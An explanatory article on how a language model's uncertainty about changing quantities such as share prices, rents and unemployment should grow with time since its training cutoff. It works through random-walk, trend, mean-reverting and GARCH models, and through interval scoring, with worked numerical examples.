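# How Uncertainty Should Grow With Time in AI Estimates of Changing Quantities

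## Why an estimate loses precision after training ends

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a body of text that stops at some date, its training cutoff. People then use the model for months or years, during which many of the numbers in that text go out of date, such as share prices, rents, populations, interest rates and sporting records. When someone asks for the current value of such a number and the model has no way to look it up, the answer is a forecast from the last value in the training text. Statisticians have long studied such forecasts, and their methods give a fair idea of how wide the range around the answer should be.

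For example, a share might stand at $100 when the training text ends, with no trend in its price and a volatility of 30% a year. Volatility here means the standard deviation of the price's unpredictable change, and 30% is an invented figure, though a reasonable one for a single company. One month later, the best single guess is $100, and a range that should contain the true price nine times in ten runs from about $87 to $115. After eighteen months, the best guess is still $100, but the range runs from about $55 to $183. The range extends further above $100 than below it because price changes multiply, so halving is as large a move as doubling. A model that gives only its best guess gives the same answer on both dates, although the later answer is far less likely to be close to the true price.

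A range with a stated probability, like these two, is a prediction interval. The share price is a drifting quantity, meaning its true value keeps changing after the cutoff, in any direction. The elapsed time runs from the date of the value the model learned to the date the question is about. In this example, the interval widens with the square root of the elapsed time, as the next section derives.

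### Three sources of error

The example assumed that the model remembered the $100 value correctly and knew its date. Real models often have neither a correct memory nor a known date, so their intervals have to allow for errors in the remembered value and uncertainty about how much time has passed, as well as for the change since. Later sections cover each of these separately.

Models often give wrong or incomplete answers even about events well inside their training period. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a large set of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, using another model to score each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. On events before the date when each model's performance first dropped, xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 0.72 and Google's small Gemma 3 4B 0.36. Gemma declined to answer 0.4%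 of those early questions, so nearly all of its shortfall came from wrong or incomplete answers. Most of the questions were about names, dates and events rather than prices or populations, so the scores can't be converted into a percentage error for recalled quantities, but they do show that it is unsafe to treat a remembered value as exact.

Recall error matters more for quantities that change less. Suppose a model remembers old values to within about 5%. The share's change over eighteen months has a standard deviation of about 37%, so recall error adds little to the total uncertainty. If a city's average rent moves unpredictably by 4% a year, its change over the same period has a standard deviation of about 5%, which is as large as the recall error.

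Uncertainty about elapsed time is separate, because it concerns how long a period the other calculation should cover. A trained model has no internal clock, so it has to guess today's date unless the prompt or the surrounding software supplies it. If the guess is a year too early, the resulting interval will be right for that earlier date instead of today. The starting date is also uncertain, because the remembered value can be much older than the training cutoff.

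### Which quantities drift

Some quantities do not change over time, such as the boiling point of ethanol or any figure tied to a date, like a city's population at a particular census. The interval for these should reflect only recall error and stay the same width however long ago training ended. The wording of a question can determine whether its answer changes over time. For example, adding "in 2021" to "the population of Montreal" makes the answer fixed.

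Some changing quantities move much faster than others. With the volatility of 4% assumed above, a rent of $2,000 has a 90% interval of roughly $1,960 to $2,040 after a month and $1,845 to $2,170 after eighteen. A model that ignored this modest spread would often still give a usable estimate. The share price, over the same eighteen months, could plausibly halve or nearly double. A model therefore needs some idea of how fast each quantity moves, rather than a general habit of sounding less sure about everything.

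Yes-or-no facts lose their reliability differently from numerical estimates. If a minister has a 10% chance of leaving office in any year, a model that last saw the minister in post should put the probability that the minister is still there at about 85% after eighteen months. A single probability between 0 and 1 expresses all of this uncertainty, whereas a numerical estimate needs a centre and a width, and the width has no upper limit. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) criticise existing tests of forecasting by language models for consisting mostly of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although many decisions depend on how much rather than whether. They also note that current models give intervals naturally. For example, when asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 offers a range without being told to.

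### Scoring an interval

The most obvious test of a set of 90% intervals is to count how many contain the true value. This share, called coverage, should be about 90%. But coverage alone is easy to game. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has 100% coverage. A model could also hit the 90% target exactly by giving an infinite interval on nine questions out of ten and, on the tenth, an interval so narrow that it misses the true value.

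An honest model can also pass the coverage test by accident when a quantity drifts. For example, it might give the interval $62 to $160 for the share price whether one month has passed or eighteen. The interval contains the true price almost always after one month and 80% of the time after eighteen. If half the questions are of each sort, overall coverage matches the 90% target even though the interval doesn't widen with time. Coverage therefore means little for drifting quantities unless it is calculated separately for each elapsed time.

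What coverage leaves out is sharpness, the narrowness of the intervals. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

where α is the permitted rate of misses, 0.10 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better. The first term charges for width. The other two charge for a miss in proportion to its distance, and with α at 0.10 each dollar of distance costs 20 points.

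Suppose the share is worth $130 after eighteen months. An interval of $87 to $115 is 28 wide and misses by 15, so it scores 28 + 20 × 15 = 328. The interval of $55 to $183 contains the value, so it scores its width, 128. If the price had been $105, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 28 against 128. A single question is therefore weak evidence of which interval width is better, and the score is useful mainly as an average over many questions.

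The factor 2/α ensures that an honest interval gets the best average score. Raising the upper end of an interval by one dollar always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the true value lies above the interval. These two effects balance on average when the chance of a value above the interval is α/2, or 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the interval with the best average score leaves 5% on each side, as an honest 90% interval does. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

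Scores in dollars have one drawback: a question about a national budget would swamp a thousand questions about rents. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of *l*, *u* and *y* first, so that a miss of 10% costs the same at any scale. (This works only for quantities that stay above zero, which rules out some interest rates and most balances.) Applied to the share after eighteen months, under the assumptions made at the start, the log version gives these averages:

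| Interval given after eighteen months | Coverage | Average log interval score |
|---|---|---|
| $87 to $115, the right width after one month | 30% | 3.73 |
| $55 to $183, the honest width | 90% | 1.52 |
| $30 to $335, twice the honest width in logarithms | 99.9% | 2.42 |

If a model recalls the old price exactly but keeps the interval width suited to one month of change, its 90% interval would contain the current price only three times in ten. The very wide interval has the best coverage of the three but still scores worse than the one whose width matches the actual uncertainty.

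Real models can also rank differently on coverage and log score. When Qin and Andriushchenko let models search a collection of news articles before answering, GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than the newer GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better log score, and its intervals were closer to the outcomes.

### Answering from memory

The cleanest setting for studying this is a model that answers from memory, with no search tool and no documents in the prompt. Qin and Andriushchenko call their version "zero-shot", in which the model is given only the question. The width of its interval then comes from its own estimate of what it knows and how old that knowledge is.

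Many assistants can now search the web, which is plainly better than estimating when the question is about a share price. But search is not always available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search as one of several tools that developers may use with that model, and Anthropic's *Models overview* mentions that an organisation's administrator can disable search. Even when search is available, Pęzik and colleagues warn that models may fail to identify a question as time-sensitive if its wording doesn't show it, or may get incomplete results when they do search.

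Researchers indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, without search, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff that their tests indicated for the model. Llama answered from older, less protective American standards, and its answer didn't indicate that the information might be out of date, so a user would have had no reason to check.

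Even a successful search leaves a gap between the date of the retrieved figure and the date being estimated. The articles available to the models in *QuantSightBench* ended in August 2025, and the questions concerned outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. Even the latest figure in the collection could be up to five months old by the date in question. The calculation is the same as for a remembered value, but with a smaller gap.

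### How old a model's knowledge is in use

Laboratories publish cutoffs for many of their models, but not all. Anthropic gives two dates in *Claude Fable 5.1*. The training data cutoff is the date when the training text ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both are in June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they can differ. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives a reliable cutoff of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025. The reliable date is the better starting point for measuring elapsed time, because the training data contains comparatively little about its final months.

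The table counts months from the end of the cutoff month. The release date of GPT-6 Astra comes from the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The other dates come from the laboratories' documentation, including Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Months behind at release | Months behind on 5 December 2026 |
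|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 to 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | 5 |

The newest models are in much the same position. All four models in Anthropic's current lineup, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5, have a cutoff of June 2026. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 18 May 2026, six months before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026.

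Most of a model's use comes after the first day. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5.1 available until at least 1 September 2027, when its knowledge will be fourteen months old, and Fable 5 until at least 9 June 2027, when its knowledge will be sixteen months old. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still in the regular lineup in September 2026, nineteen months after its reliable cutoff of February 2025. The eighteen months in the share example are long but realistic.

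For some quantities the true gap is longer than any of these figures. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that in some domains its knowledge may be "limited to January 2025". On 5 December 2026 the model could therefore be eight months out of date on one subject and twenty-two months on another, so a single allowance for elapsed time would be wrong for at least one of them.

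Pęzik and colleagues found signs of the same unevenness by testing models for dates at which their scores suddenly fall. GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell in September 2023, ten months before its developer's declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, from an average of 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. They suggest that the earlier drop may mark the end of a first phase of training, with patchier additions afterwards. That is possible, but models from Moonshot, Mistral and Google show a first drop within a week of the same date, and four developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting text at the same time. Something about the questions, or about the web's coverage of those years, seems at least as good an explanation. Either way, a model's knowledge of the last year or two before its cutoff can be thin, and the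 latest value it learned for a given rent or population may date from well before the declared cutoff.

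## Random walks and the square root of elapsed time

The simplest model of a drifting quantity is a random walk. In each period the quantity moves by a random amount, and the moves are independent, average zero and have the same spread. The direction of the next move is unpredictable, but we can estimate its likely size from past moves. From that we can work out how far the quantity will probably be from its starting value after any number of periods.

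### Adding up independent changes

Suppose a price goes up or down by $10 each year, with equal chances. Over two years, the price can follow four equally likely paths: up twice (+20), up then down (0), down then up (0), and down twice (−20). The average squared distance from the start is (400 + 0 + 0 + 400)/4 = 200, twice the one-year average of 100. The typical distance is the square root of 200, about $14 instead of $20, because the second move cancels the first in half of the paths.

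The same holds for moves of any size. The value after h periods is

y_h = y₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_h

where y₀ is the value at the remembered date and each e is one period's change, with standard deviation σ. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of two changes added together is

Var(e₁ + e₂) = Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + 2 Cov(e₁, e₂)

The covariance in the last term measures how much the two changes tend to move in the same direction. It is zero for independent changes, so their variances simply add. Each of the h changes has variance σ², so the total change has variance hσ² and standard deviation σ√h. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, calls this the "square root of time" rule and considers it the random walk's most important property.

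The derivation works even if the changes are not normally distributed. It uses the normal distribution only at the last step, to convert a standard deviation into an interval. 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. Single changes are often not normally distributed, but the sum of many independent changes usually is, at least approximately.

Volatility and elapsed time must use the same unit of time. Nau finds that monthly changes in the S&P 500 index of American shares had a standard deviation of 4.2% between 1950 and 2009. A year is 12 months, so the yearly standard deviation is 4.2% × √12, or about 14.5%. A common mistake is to multiply by 12 instead, which gives about 50%.

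Under this rule, an interval widens fastest at the start, and its width doubles each time the elapsed time quadruples. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge ages from two months to fourteen during its first year of use, so its interval for a random walk should become √7, or about 2.6, times as wide. A second year of use would widen the interval by only another 36%.

### Levels and logarithms

If the typical size of a change doesn't depend on the level of the quantity, the 90% interval is

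y₀ ± 1.645 σ√h

This form suits interest rates, temperatures and trade balances, which can pass through zero. Nau uses it for the price of the euro in dollars. The last value in his data is 1.418, and the daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.00775. Over 20 trading days the standard deviation grows to 0.00775 × √20, or 0.035. His 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the last value, from 1.350 to 1.486.

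Most prices and populations move in proportion to their size. In Nau's data, monthly changes in the S&P 500, measured in points, became far larger as the index rose, while the percentage changes stayed at around 4% for most of six decades. For quantities like these, the logarithm follows the random walk and the limits multiply:

y₀ × exp(±1.645 σ√h)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the change in the natural logarithm, so 0.20 means moves of roughly 20%.

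Suppose a price is $100 in a language model's training data, with a yearly volatility of 0.20 and no trend. That volatility is lower than that of the single company's share in the earlier example and higher than that of the S&P 500. After fourteen months, h is 14/12 = 1.167 years and √h is 1.080, so the standard deviation is 0.216. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.355, and exp(0.355) is 1.43. The limits are 100 × 1.43 = 143 and 100 ÷ 1.43 = 70. The table compares this calculation with the one in levels, where σ is $20 a year.

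| Elapsed time | 90% interval in logarithms | 90% interval in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $85 to $118 | $84 to $116 |
| 14 months | $70 to $143 | $64 to $136 |
| 4 years | $52 to $193 | $34 to $166 |

The choice between levels and logarithms hardly matters over a few months, but it does over years. After a little more than nine years, the interval in levels would include negative prices. If a quantity follows a random walk in logarithms, the interval's width in logarithms grows with √h. Its width in dollars grows somewhat faster, because the upper limit moves away from the centre faster than √h. "Width" below means the width in logarithms.

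### Adding recall error

So far the model has remembered the $100 correctly. If it hasn't, and its recall error is independent of the later change in price, the two variances add just as those of the yearly changes did. With s₀ for the standard deviation of the recall error, the total variance is

s₀² + hσ²

and the 90% interval is y₀ × exp(±1.645 √(s₀² + hσ²)). For the $100 price it comes out as follows.

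| Elapsed time | Perfect recall | Recall error 0.05 | Recall error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 exactly | $92 to $109 | $72 to $139 |
| 3 months | $85 to $118 | $83 to $120 | $69 to $144 |
| 14 months | $70 to $143 | $69 to $144 | $62 to $162 |
| 4 years | $52 to $193 | $52 to $194 | $48 to $209 |

In the formula, recall error can be read as extra elapsed time equal to s₀²/σ². For this price, a recall error of 0.20 is equivalent to a year, and one of 0.05 to about three weeks. A model with a recall error of 0.20 therefore starts a year along the square-root curve, past the steep part.

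Its growth curve looks nearly flat at first. Three months of elapsed time widen its interval by 12%, whereas the interval of the model with a recall error of 0.05 more than doubles. In general the width reaches twice its starting value when s₀² + hσ² = 4s₀², which is when

h = 3s₀²/σ²

That takes a little over two months with a recall error of 0.05, nine months with 0.10 and three years with 0.20.

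So a model that barely widens its intervals over half a year may be right, provided the intervals were wide enough to begin with. If they started out narrow, widening them so little is right only if the quantity hardly moves. Telling these cases apart requires measuring s₀ from the model's errors on questions about the remembered date itself.

If a model gives a wrong price for its cutoff date because it recalled a correct price from a year earlier, the error is a year's change in the price. It can be counted in either h or s₀, but counting it in both would make the interval too wide.

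### Adding an estimated trend

Many quantities also have a trend. If the average change per period, μ, were known exactly, it would move the centre of the interval by hμ and leave the width alone. In practice someone has to estimate it, most simply as the average of the last m changes:

μ̂ = (y₀ − y₋ₘ)/m

Only the first and last values appear, because everything in between cancels. The error in this estimate is the average of m unpredictable changes. Their sum has variance mσ², and dividing a sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves σ²/m. The forecast then extends the estimated trend over h periods, so the error grows h times as large and its variance h² times, to h²σ²/m. Past changes are independent of future ones, so this adds to the hσ² from before:

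σ²(h + h²/m)

The two terms are equal when h = m, so that the forecast covers as many time steps as the data. When h is much larger than m, the second term dominates, the standard deviation approaches σh/√m, and the width grows in proportion to h instead of √h. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos give the same result in the *Prediction intervals* section of their forecasting textbook, as σ√(h(1 + h/T)), where T is the length of the series.

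Suppose the trend of the $100 price is estimated from five years of past data and comes out at zero. The interval is then $67 to $148 after fourteen months, 11% wider than without the extra term, and $41 to $242 after four years, 34% wider. For a language model about a year past its cutoff, uncertainty about the trend usually widens the interval only modestly. It matters much more in long-range forecasts made from a short record.

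(Recall error complicates this slightly. A model that works out the trend from remembered values uses y₀ twice, once as the starting point and once in the slope, so an error in y₀ counts 1 + h/m times.)

Forecasting software doesn't always include the second term. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) describes two functions in one package for the statistical language R that fit the same random walk with a trend, but only one allows for uncertainty in the trend. The example forecasts 40 steps ahead from 50 observations, where by the formula including that uncertainty makes the interval about a third wider.

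Assuming no trend is sometimes more accurate than estimating one. Assuming a trend of zero adds h²μ² to the average squared error, while estimating the trend adds h²σ²/m, so assuming zero is better whenever the true trend is smaller than σ/√m. For the $100 price with five years of history, that threshold is about 9% a year. In Nau's data, the S&P 500 rose by an average of 0.57% a month with a volatility of 4.2%. At those values, it takes about four and a half years of monthly figures before estimating a trend does better than assuming none. Nau assumed no trend for the euro because its average daily change over ten years was smaller than the standard error of that average.

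### Testing the formula on past technology costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the estimated-trend formula on the costs of technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and DNA sequencing. They gathered 66 series, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly values. Volatility ranges from about 0.02 a year for milk to 0.83 for DNA sequencing, and technologies that improved faster were generally more volatile.

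Forecasters usually project such costs by fitting a straight line to their logarithms and treating each year's departure from the line as temporary. Shocks then never accumulate, so the forecast intervals hardly widen with time. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with a trend and found it more accurate on average, especially at short range.

Their test is a hindcast: they pretended to stand in some past year and forecast years whose outcomes they already had. From the latest five yearly changes they estimated the trend and the volatility, then forecast each later year in the series up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the starting point forward a year and did it again. This produced 6,391 forecasts. To pool milk with DNA sequencing, they divided each error by the volatility estimated for that technology at that time. If the formula is right, the average square of these scaled errors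 should be the same for every technology:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The factor in front equals 2 when m is 5. It arises because five changes estimate volatility poorly, and if the estimate happens to be too low, the scaled errors can be very large. For the same reason, the scaled errors follow a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, and the multiplier for a 90% interval rises from 1.645 to 2.13. Someone forecasting the $100 price from only five yearly changes, with an estimated trend of zero and an estimated volatility of 0.20, should give a 90% interval of $32 to $314 for the price four years later.

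The errors grew with elapsed time much as the formula predicts, and on a logarithmic chart the observed curve runs nearly parallel to the predicted one at long range. But the observed squared errors were about twice the prediction, so intervals from the plain formula would have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. With normal errors, a nominal 90% interval would then contain the true value only about 75% of the time.

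Farmer and Lafond put the discrepancy down to autocorrelation, a tendency for one year's change to resemble the last. The covariance that vanished from the derivation is then positive. They model each change as

change in year t = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

so that a share θ of each year's shock v carries over into the next. Neighbouring changes then have a correlation of ρ = θ/(1 + θ²). With the trend known, the variance after h years becomes

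σ² × [h(1 + 2ρ) − 2ρ]

which still grows in proportion to h at long range, only more steeply. The value of θ that best matched the observed errors was 0.63. This makes ρ about 0.45 and nearly doubles the long-range variance. With that value the predictions agreed well with the errors at almost every distance from 1 to 20 years, and the distribution of errors was close to the predicted Student t.

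This is good evidence for the shape of the growth curve and weaker evidence for its height, since Farmer and Lafond chose θ to make the height fit. When they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was about 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected as too small to explain the errors. Part of the autocorrelation probably comes from the data, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a pure random walk over each year gives neighbouring changes a correlation of about 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27. The rest of the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 could be real persistence or other faults in the model that a larger θ compensates for. Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

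The choice of technologies also limits the result. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from one book published in 1972, so many of the series cover the same decades. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, which are closer to the prices people ask language models about. They also selected the technologies using each full series, including years that the hindcasts treated as the future, which may have favoured technologies with steady trends. However, when they repeatedly discarded a random half of the technologies, the growth of the errors kept the same shape.

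They also forecast future solar module costs. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Using 33 past changes, a trend of −10% a year and a volatility of 0.15, the method gave a probability of about 5% that they would cost at least that much in 2030. The 90% interval for 2030 runs from about $0.03 to $0.82. The same calculation gives a median of about $0.30 for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual 2023 cost at $0.26, in 2020 dollars. The paper still uses the method to set its error ranges, and reports that renewable costs have so far typically fallen within the method's 95% intervals. That is encouraging, although costs would be unlikely to fall outside intervals this wide.

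Forecasts for related technologies can all miss in the same direction. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison in which experts and statistical models forecast the costs of six energy technologies, and all the methods tended to predict slower falls than occurred. But in Farmer and Lafond's much broader set, long-range progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The formula can be right for one quantity even when the errors in a group of related forecasts are correlated, so fifty questions about energy prices test a model's intervals much less than fifty independent questions would.

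### In what sense a benchmark width is correct

A benchmark width is the right one for someone who believes a particular statistical model and has particular information. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, call a forecast "ideal" if it matches the true distribution of the outcome given everything known when it was made. If a price follows a random walk in logarithms with a volatility of 0.20, and all anyone knows is that it was $100 fourteen months ago, the ideal 90% interval is $70 to $143. By the previous section's argument about the interval score, any other interval would score worse on average.

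The penalty for a wrong width grows with the size of the error. If errors are normally distributed, an interval 20% too narrow or too wide scores about 5% worse than one of the correct width. The penalty is about 50% at half the correct width and about 60% at twice the correct width. A language model therefore gains little by matching the benchmark exactly, but its score suffers considerably if its width is wrong by a factor of two.

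Someone with more information should often give a narrower interval. If the training text mentions a signed contract that fixes a price for two years, the random walk is irrelevant. But extra information can also help very little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time alone with forecasts that also use cumulative production, a long-established predictor of falling costs. The two sets of forecasts usually had errors of the same sign and similar size, and knowing production improved the forecasts only slightly.

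The benchmark also changes with the statistical assumptions. When Nau estimated the euro's volatility using data from 2008 onward instead of the whole decade, his 95% interval for the same day widened from 1.350–1.486 to 1.306–1.530. Both intervals follow from the formula. Quantities that return to a usual level, or that jump, need a different formula.

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that intervals computed from a best-fitting model tend to be too narrow, because such models often forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data. Farmer and Lafond's factor of 1.4 is an example. More elaborate models can also have this problem. Grob and colleagues tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland up to a year ahead, and found that the simplest models, including a no-change forecast with normal errors, generally gave probabilities that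 matched the outcomes. One family of much larger models, which forecast many economic series jointly, tended to be overconfident, especially in the United States around the global financial crisis and in the euro area when inflation rose after the pandemic.

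## Quantities that revert, jump or change their volatility

Many of the numbers people ask about don't follow a random walk, which has no usual level to return to, keeps the same volatility and moves in every period. Unemployment tends to fall back after a recession, share prices go through calm and turbulent spells, and a minimum wage can stay the same for years. For each of these, the √h rule gives an interval that is too wide, too narrow or the wrong shape, and the size of the error depends on how much time has passed.

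### Returning to a usual level

Suppose a recession has pushed unemployment from 5% to 8%. Most forecasters would expect it to come back down over several years. The standard model of this behaviour, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, is a random walk with a pull toward a long-run mean m. The expected distance from the mean shrinks at a rate κ (kappa), so after h years the centre of the interval is

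m + (y₀ − m) × e^(−κh)

The pull also wears away the unpredictable changes. If a shock raised unemployment by one point s years ago, only e^(−κs) of a point remains, and the contribution to the variance is the square of that. Adding up the shocks over the whole elapsed time gives a variance of

σ²(1 − e^(−2κh))/(2κ)

When h is small, this is close to hσ², the random walk's variance. When h is large, the exponential term vanishes and the variance settles at σ²/(2κ). The standard deviation therefore grows like the square root of h at first and then flattens.

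The table uses invented figures. Unemployment was 8% at the remembered date, its long-run mean is 5%, κ is 0.3 and σ is one percentage point a year. With this κ, half of any distance from the mean disappears in 2.3 years (ln 2 divided by κ).

| Elapsed time | Centre with reversion | 90% interval with reversion | 90% interval for a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8% | 7.0% to 8.6% | 7.2% to 8.8% |
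| 14 months | 7.1% | 5.6% to 8.6% | 6.2% to 9.8% |
| 4 years | 5.9% | 3.9% to 7.9% | 4.7% to 11.3% |
| 10 years | 5.1% | 3.0% to 7.3% | 2.8% to 13.2% |

The reverting interval is hardly wider after ten years than after four. Its centre also has to be right. If a language model gave intervals of exactly these widths but kept them centred on 8%, they would contain the true rate 75% of the time after fourteen months, 48% after four years and 29% after ten. If a model's training text ends at the bottom of a recession, its estimates should include some recovery since then.

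Recall error matters less as time passes because the starting value itself matters less. An error of half a point in the remembered rate moves the centre by only 0.15 points after four years. The effect of an error in the long-run mean, m, grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−κh). If the standard deviation of that error is one point, the interval after ten years should be about 2.6 points either side of the centre instead of 2.1.

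*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) covers ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, with roughly 150 years of data for each series. To measure how fast the variables revert, it estimates φ, the share of the distance from the mean that remains after a year (φ = e^(−κ) in the notation above). The median estimate was 0.62 for inflation, which means that half the distance disappears in about a year and a half. It was 0.88 for real exchange rates and 0.90 for short-term interest rates, so halving the distance takes between five and seven years. Long-term interest rates had a median estimate of 1.00 and showed no sign of reverting.

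They also tested what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong model. Starting from many past years, they gave 68% intervals for each variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. For variables that plausibly revert, such as inflation and economic growth, the random walk's ten-year intervals were more than four times as long as a reverting model's. The random walk's intervals contained the outcome in 95% of cases, far more than intended, compared with 70% for the reverting model, and their interval scores were about three times as bad. For highly persistent variables, such as interest rates, the random walk had better coverage (70% against 55%), but the two models' interval scores were almost the same.

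So wrongly assuming a random walk was the worse mistake, at least at ten years. But the reverting model was partly protected, because Lunsford and West estimated φ from the data each time and switched to a random walk whenever the estimate reached one. A forecaster who simply assumed fast reversion wouldn't have had that protection. At fifty years no model was well calibrated. These tests also provide less information than the number of series suggests, because each series contains only about ten separate ten-year periods and many of the countries went through the same wars and oil shocks.

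### Calm and turbulent periods

Large moves in share prices tend to come close together. A day with a 4% fall is more likely than an ordinary day to be followed by another large move, though in which direction is anyone's guess. Engle, in *GARCH 101*, explains that the usual statistical methods assume errors of the same expected size throughout, whereas users increasingly want forecasts of that size. Engle's ARCH model (for "autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity") forecasts the variance from the squares of recent changes. GARCH, a later generalisation, also uses the previous variance. Its most common version, GARCH(1,1), is

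σ²_{t+1} = ω + αe²_t + βσ²_t

where e_t is today's unpredictable change and σ²_t is the variance that the model expected for today. If α + β is below one, the variance has a long-run level, σ̄² = ω/(1 − α − β). The textbook section *Forecasting Conditional Volatility from ARCH Models* shows that the expected distance from this level shrinks by a factor of α + β each day. Adding up the expected variances for h days gives

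hσ̄² + (σ₁² − σ̄²) × (1 − (α + β)^h)/(1 − α − β)

where σ₁² is the variance expected for the first day. The first term is the random walk's variance, calculated with long-run volatility. The second is the effect of conditions at the starting date, and it is positive after a turbulent spell and negative after a calm one. It approaches a fixed limit, while the first term grows without end, so its share of the total shrinks.

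*Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management* (Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann, 1998) uses α = 0.10 and β = 0.85 as typical values for daily returns. With these values, the fraction at the end of the formula never exceeds 20. If volatility on the last day of the training text is twice its usual level, the variance is four times its usual level, and the total extra variance never exceeds 3 × 20 = 60 ordinary trading days' worth. The table applies this to the $100 price from the previous section, which has a long-run volatility of 0.20 a year. "Calm" means that volatility on the starting date is half its usual level, and "turbulent" means that it is double.

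| Elapsed time | Calm start | Usual volatility | Turbulent start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $97 to $103 | $95 to $105 | $91 to $109 |
| 1 month | $93 to $107 | $91 to $110 | $85 to $118 |
| 3 months | $87 to $116 | $85 to $118 | $80 to $126 |
| 14 months | $71 to $141 | $70 to $143 | $68 to $148 |

After a week, the interval from a turbulent start is more than three times as wide as the one from a calm start. After fourteen months, the turbulent start makes the interval only 10% wider than usual. Most language models are released several months after their cutoff, so they can largely ignore the state of the market at the cutoff and use long-run volatility. How safe this is depends heavily on α + β. If the sum were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the turbulent start would still widen the interval by 40% after fourteen months.

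Banks often estimated the volatility of the latest day and multiplied it by √h to get a figure for a month or a year. In a well-known criticism of this square-root rule, *Converting 1-Day Volatility to h-Day Volatility* (Diebold, Hickman and colleagues, 1997) showed that it exaggerates how much long-horizon volatility varies. Christoffersen and colleagues simulate a GARCH process and compare its correct 90-day volatility with the figures obtained by multiplying by √90. The scaled figures are right on average but vary much more than the correct ones, because the scaling treats every temporary disturbance as if it would last for 90 days. Christoffersen and colleagues also point out that the scaled figures can't be defended as cautious, since they are sometimes too low.

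The criticism applies more to the volatility used in the square-root rule than to the rule itself. As long as changes are uncorrelated, their variances add, even if the variance differs from day to day. If a forecaster multiplies *long-run* volatility by √h, the square of the result is therefore the first term of the GARCH formula, which is the right variance on average.

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested how far ahead volatility can be forecast, without assuming GARCH. They calculated returns over periods of one to twenty trading days from 6,327 daily values of the Dow Jones Composite index between 1974 and 1998. For each period length, they set a fixed interval of plus or minus two standard deviations and checked whether misses, the returns outside it, came in clusters, as they would if volatility were predictable. The misses clustered clearly for periods of up to a week, but not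 detectably beyond three weeks. Shares, bonds and currencies in four countries gave similar results. The test is weak for longer periods because the data contain only about 316 separate twenty-day periods. If around 5% of those are misses, there are only about 16 in which to find a pattern. GARCH with the values above implies that volatility should still be fairly predictable after a month, and this test might well fail to detect that.

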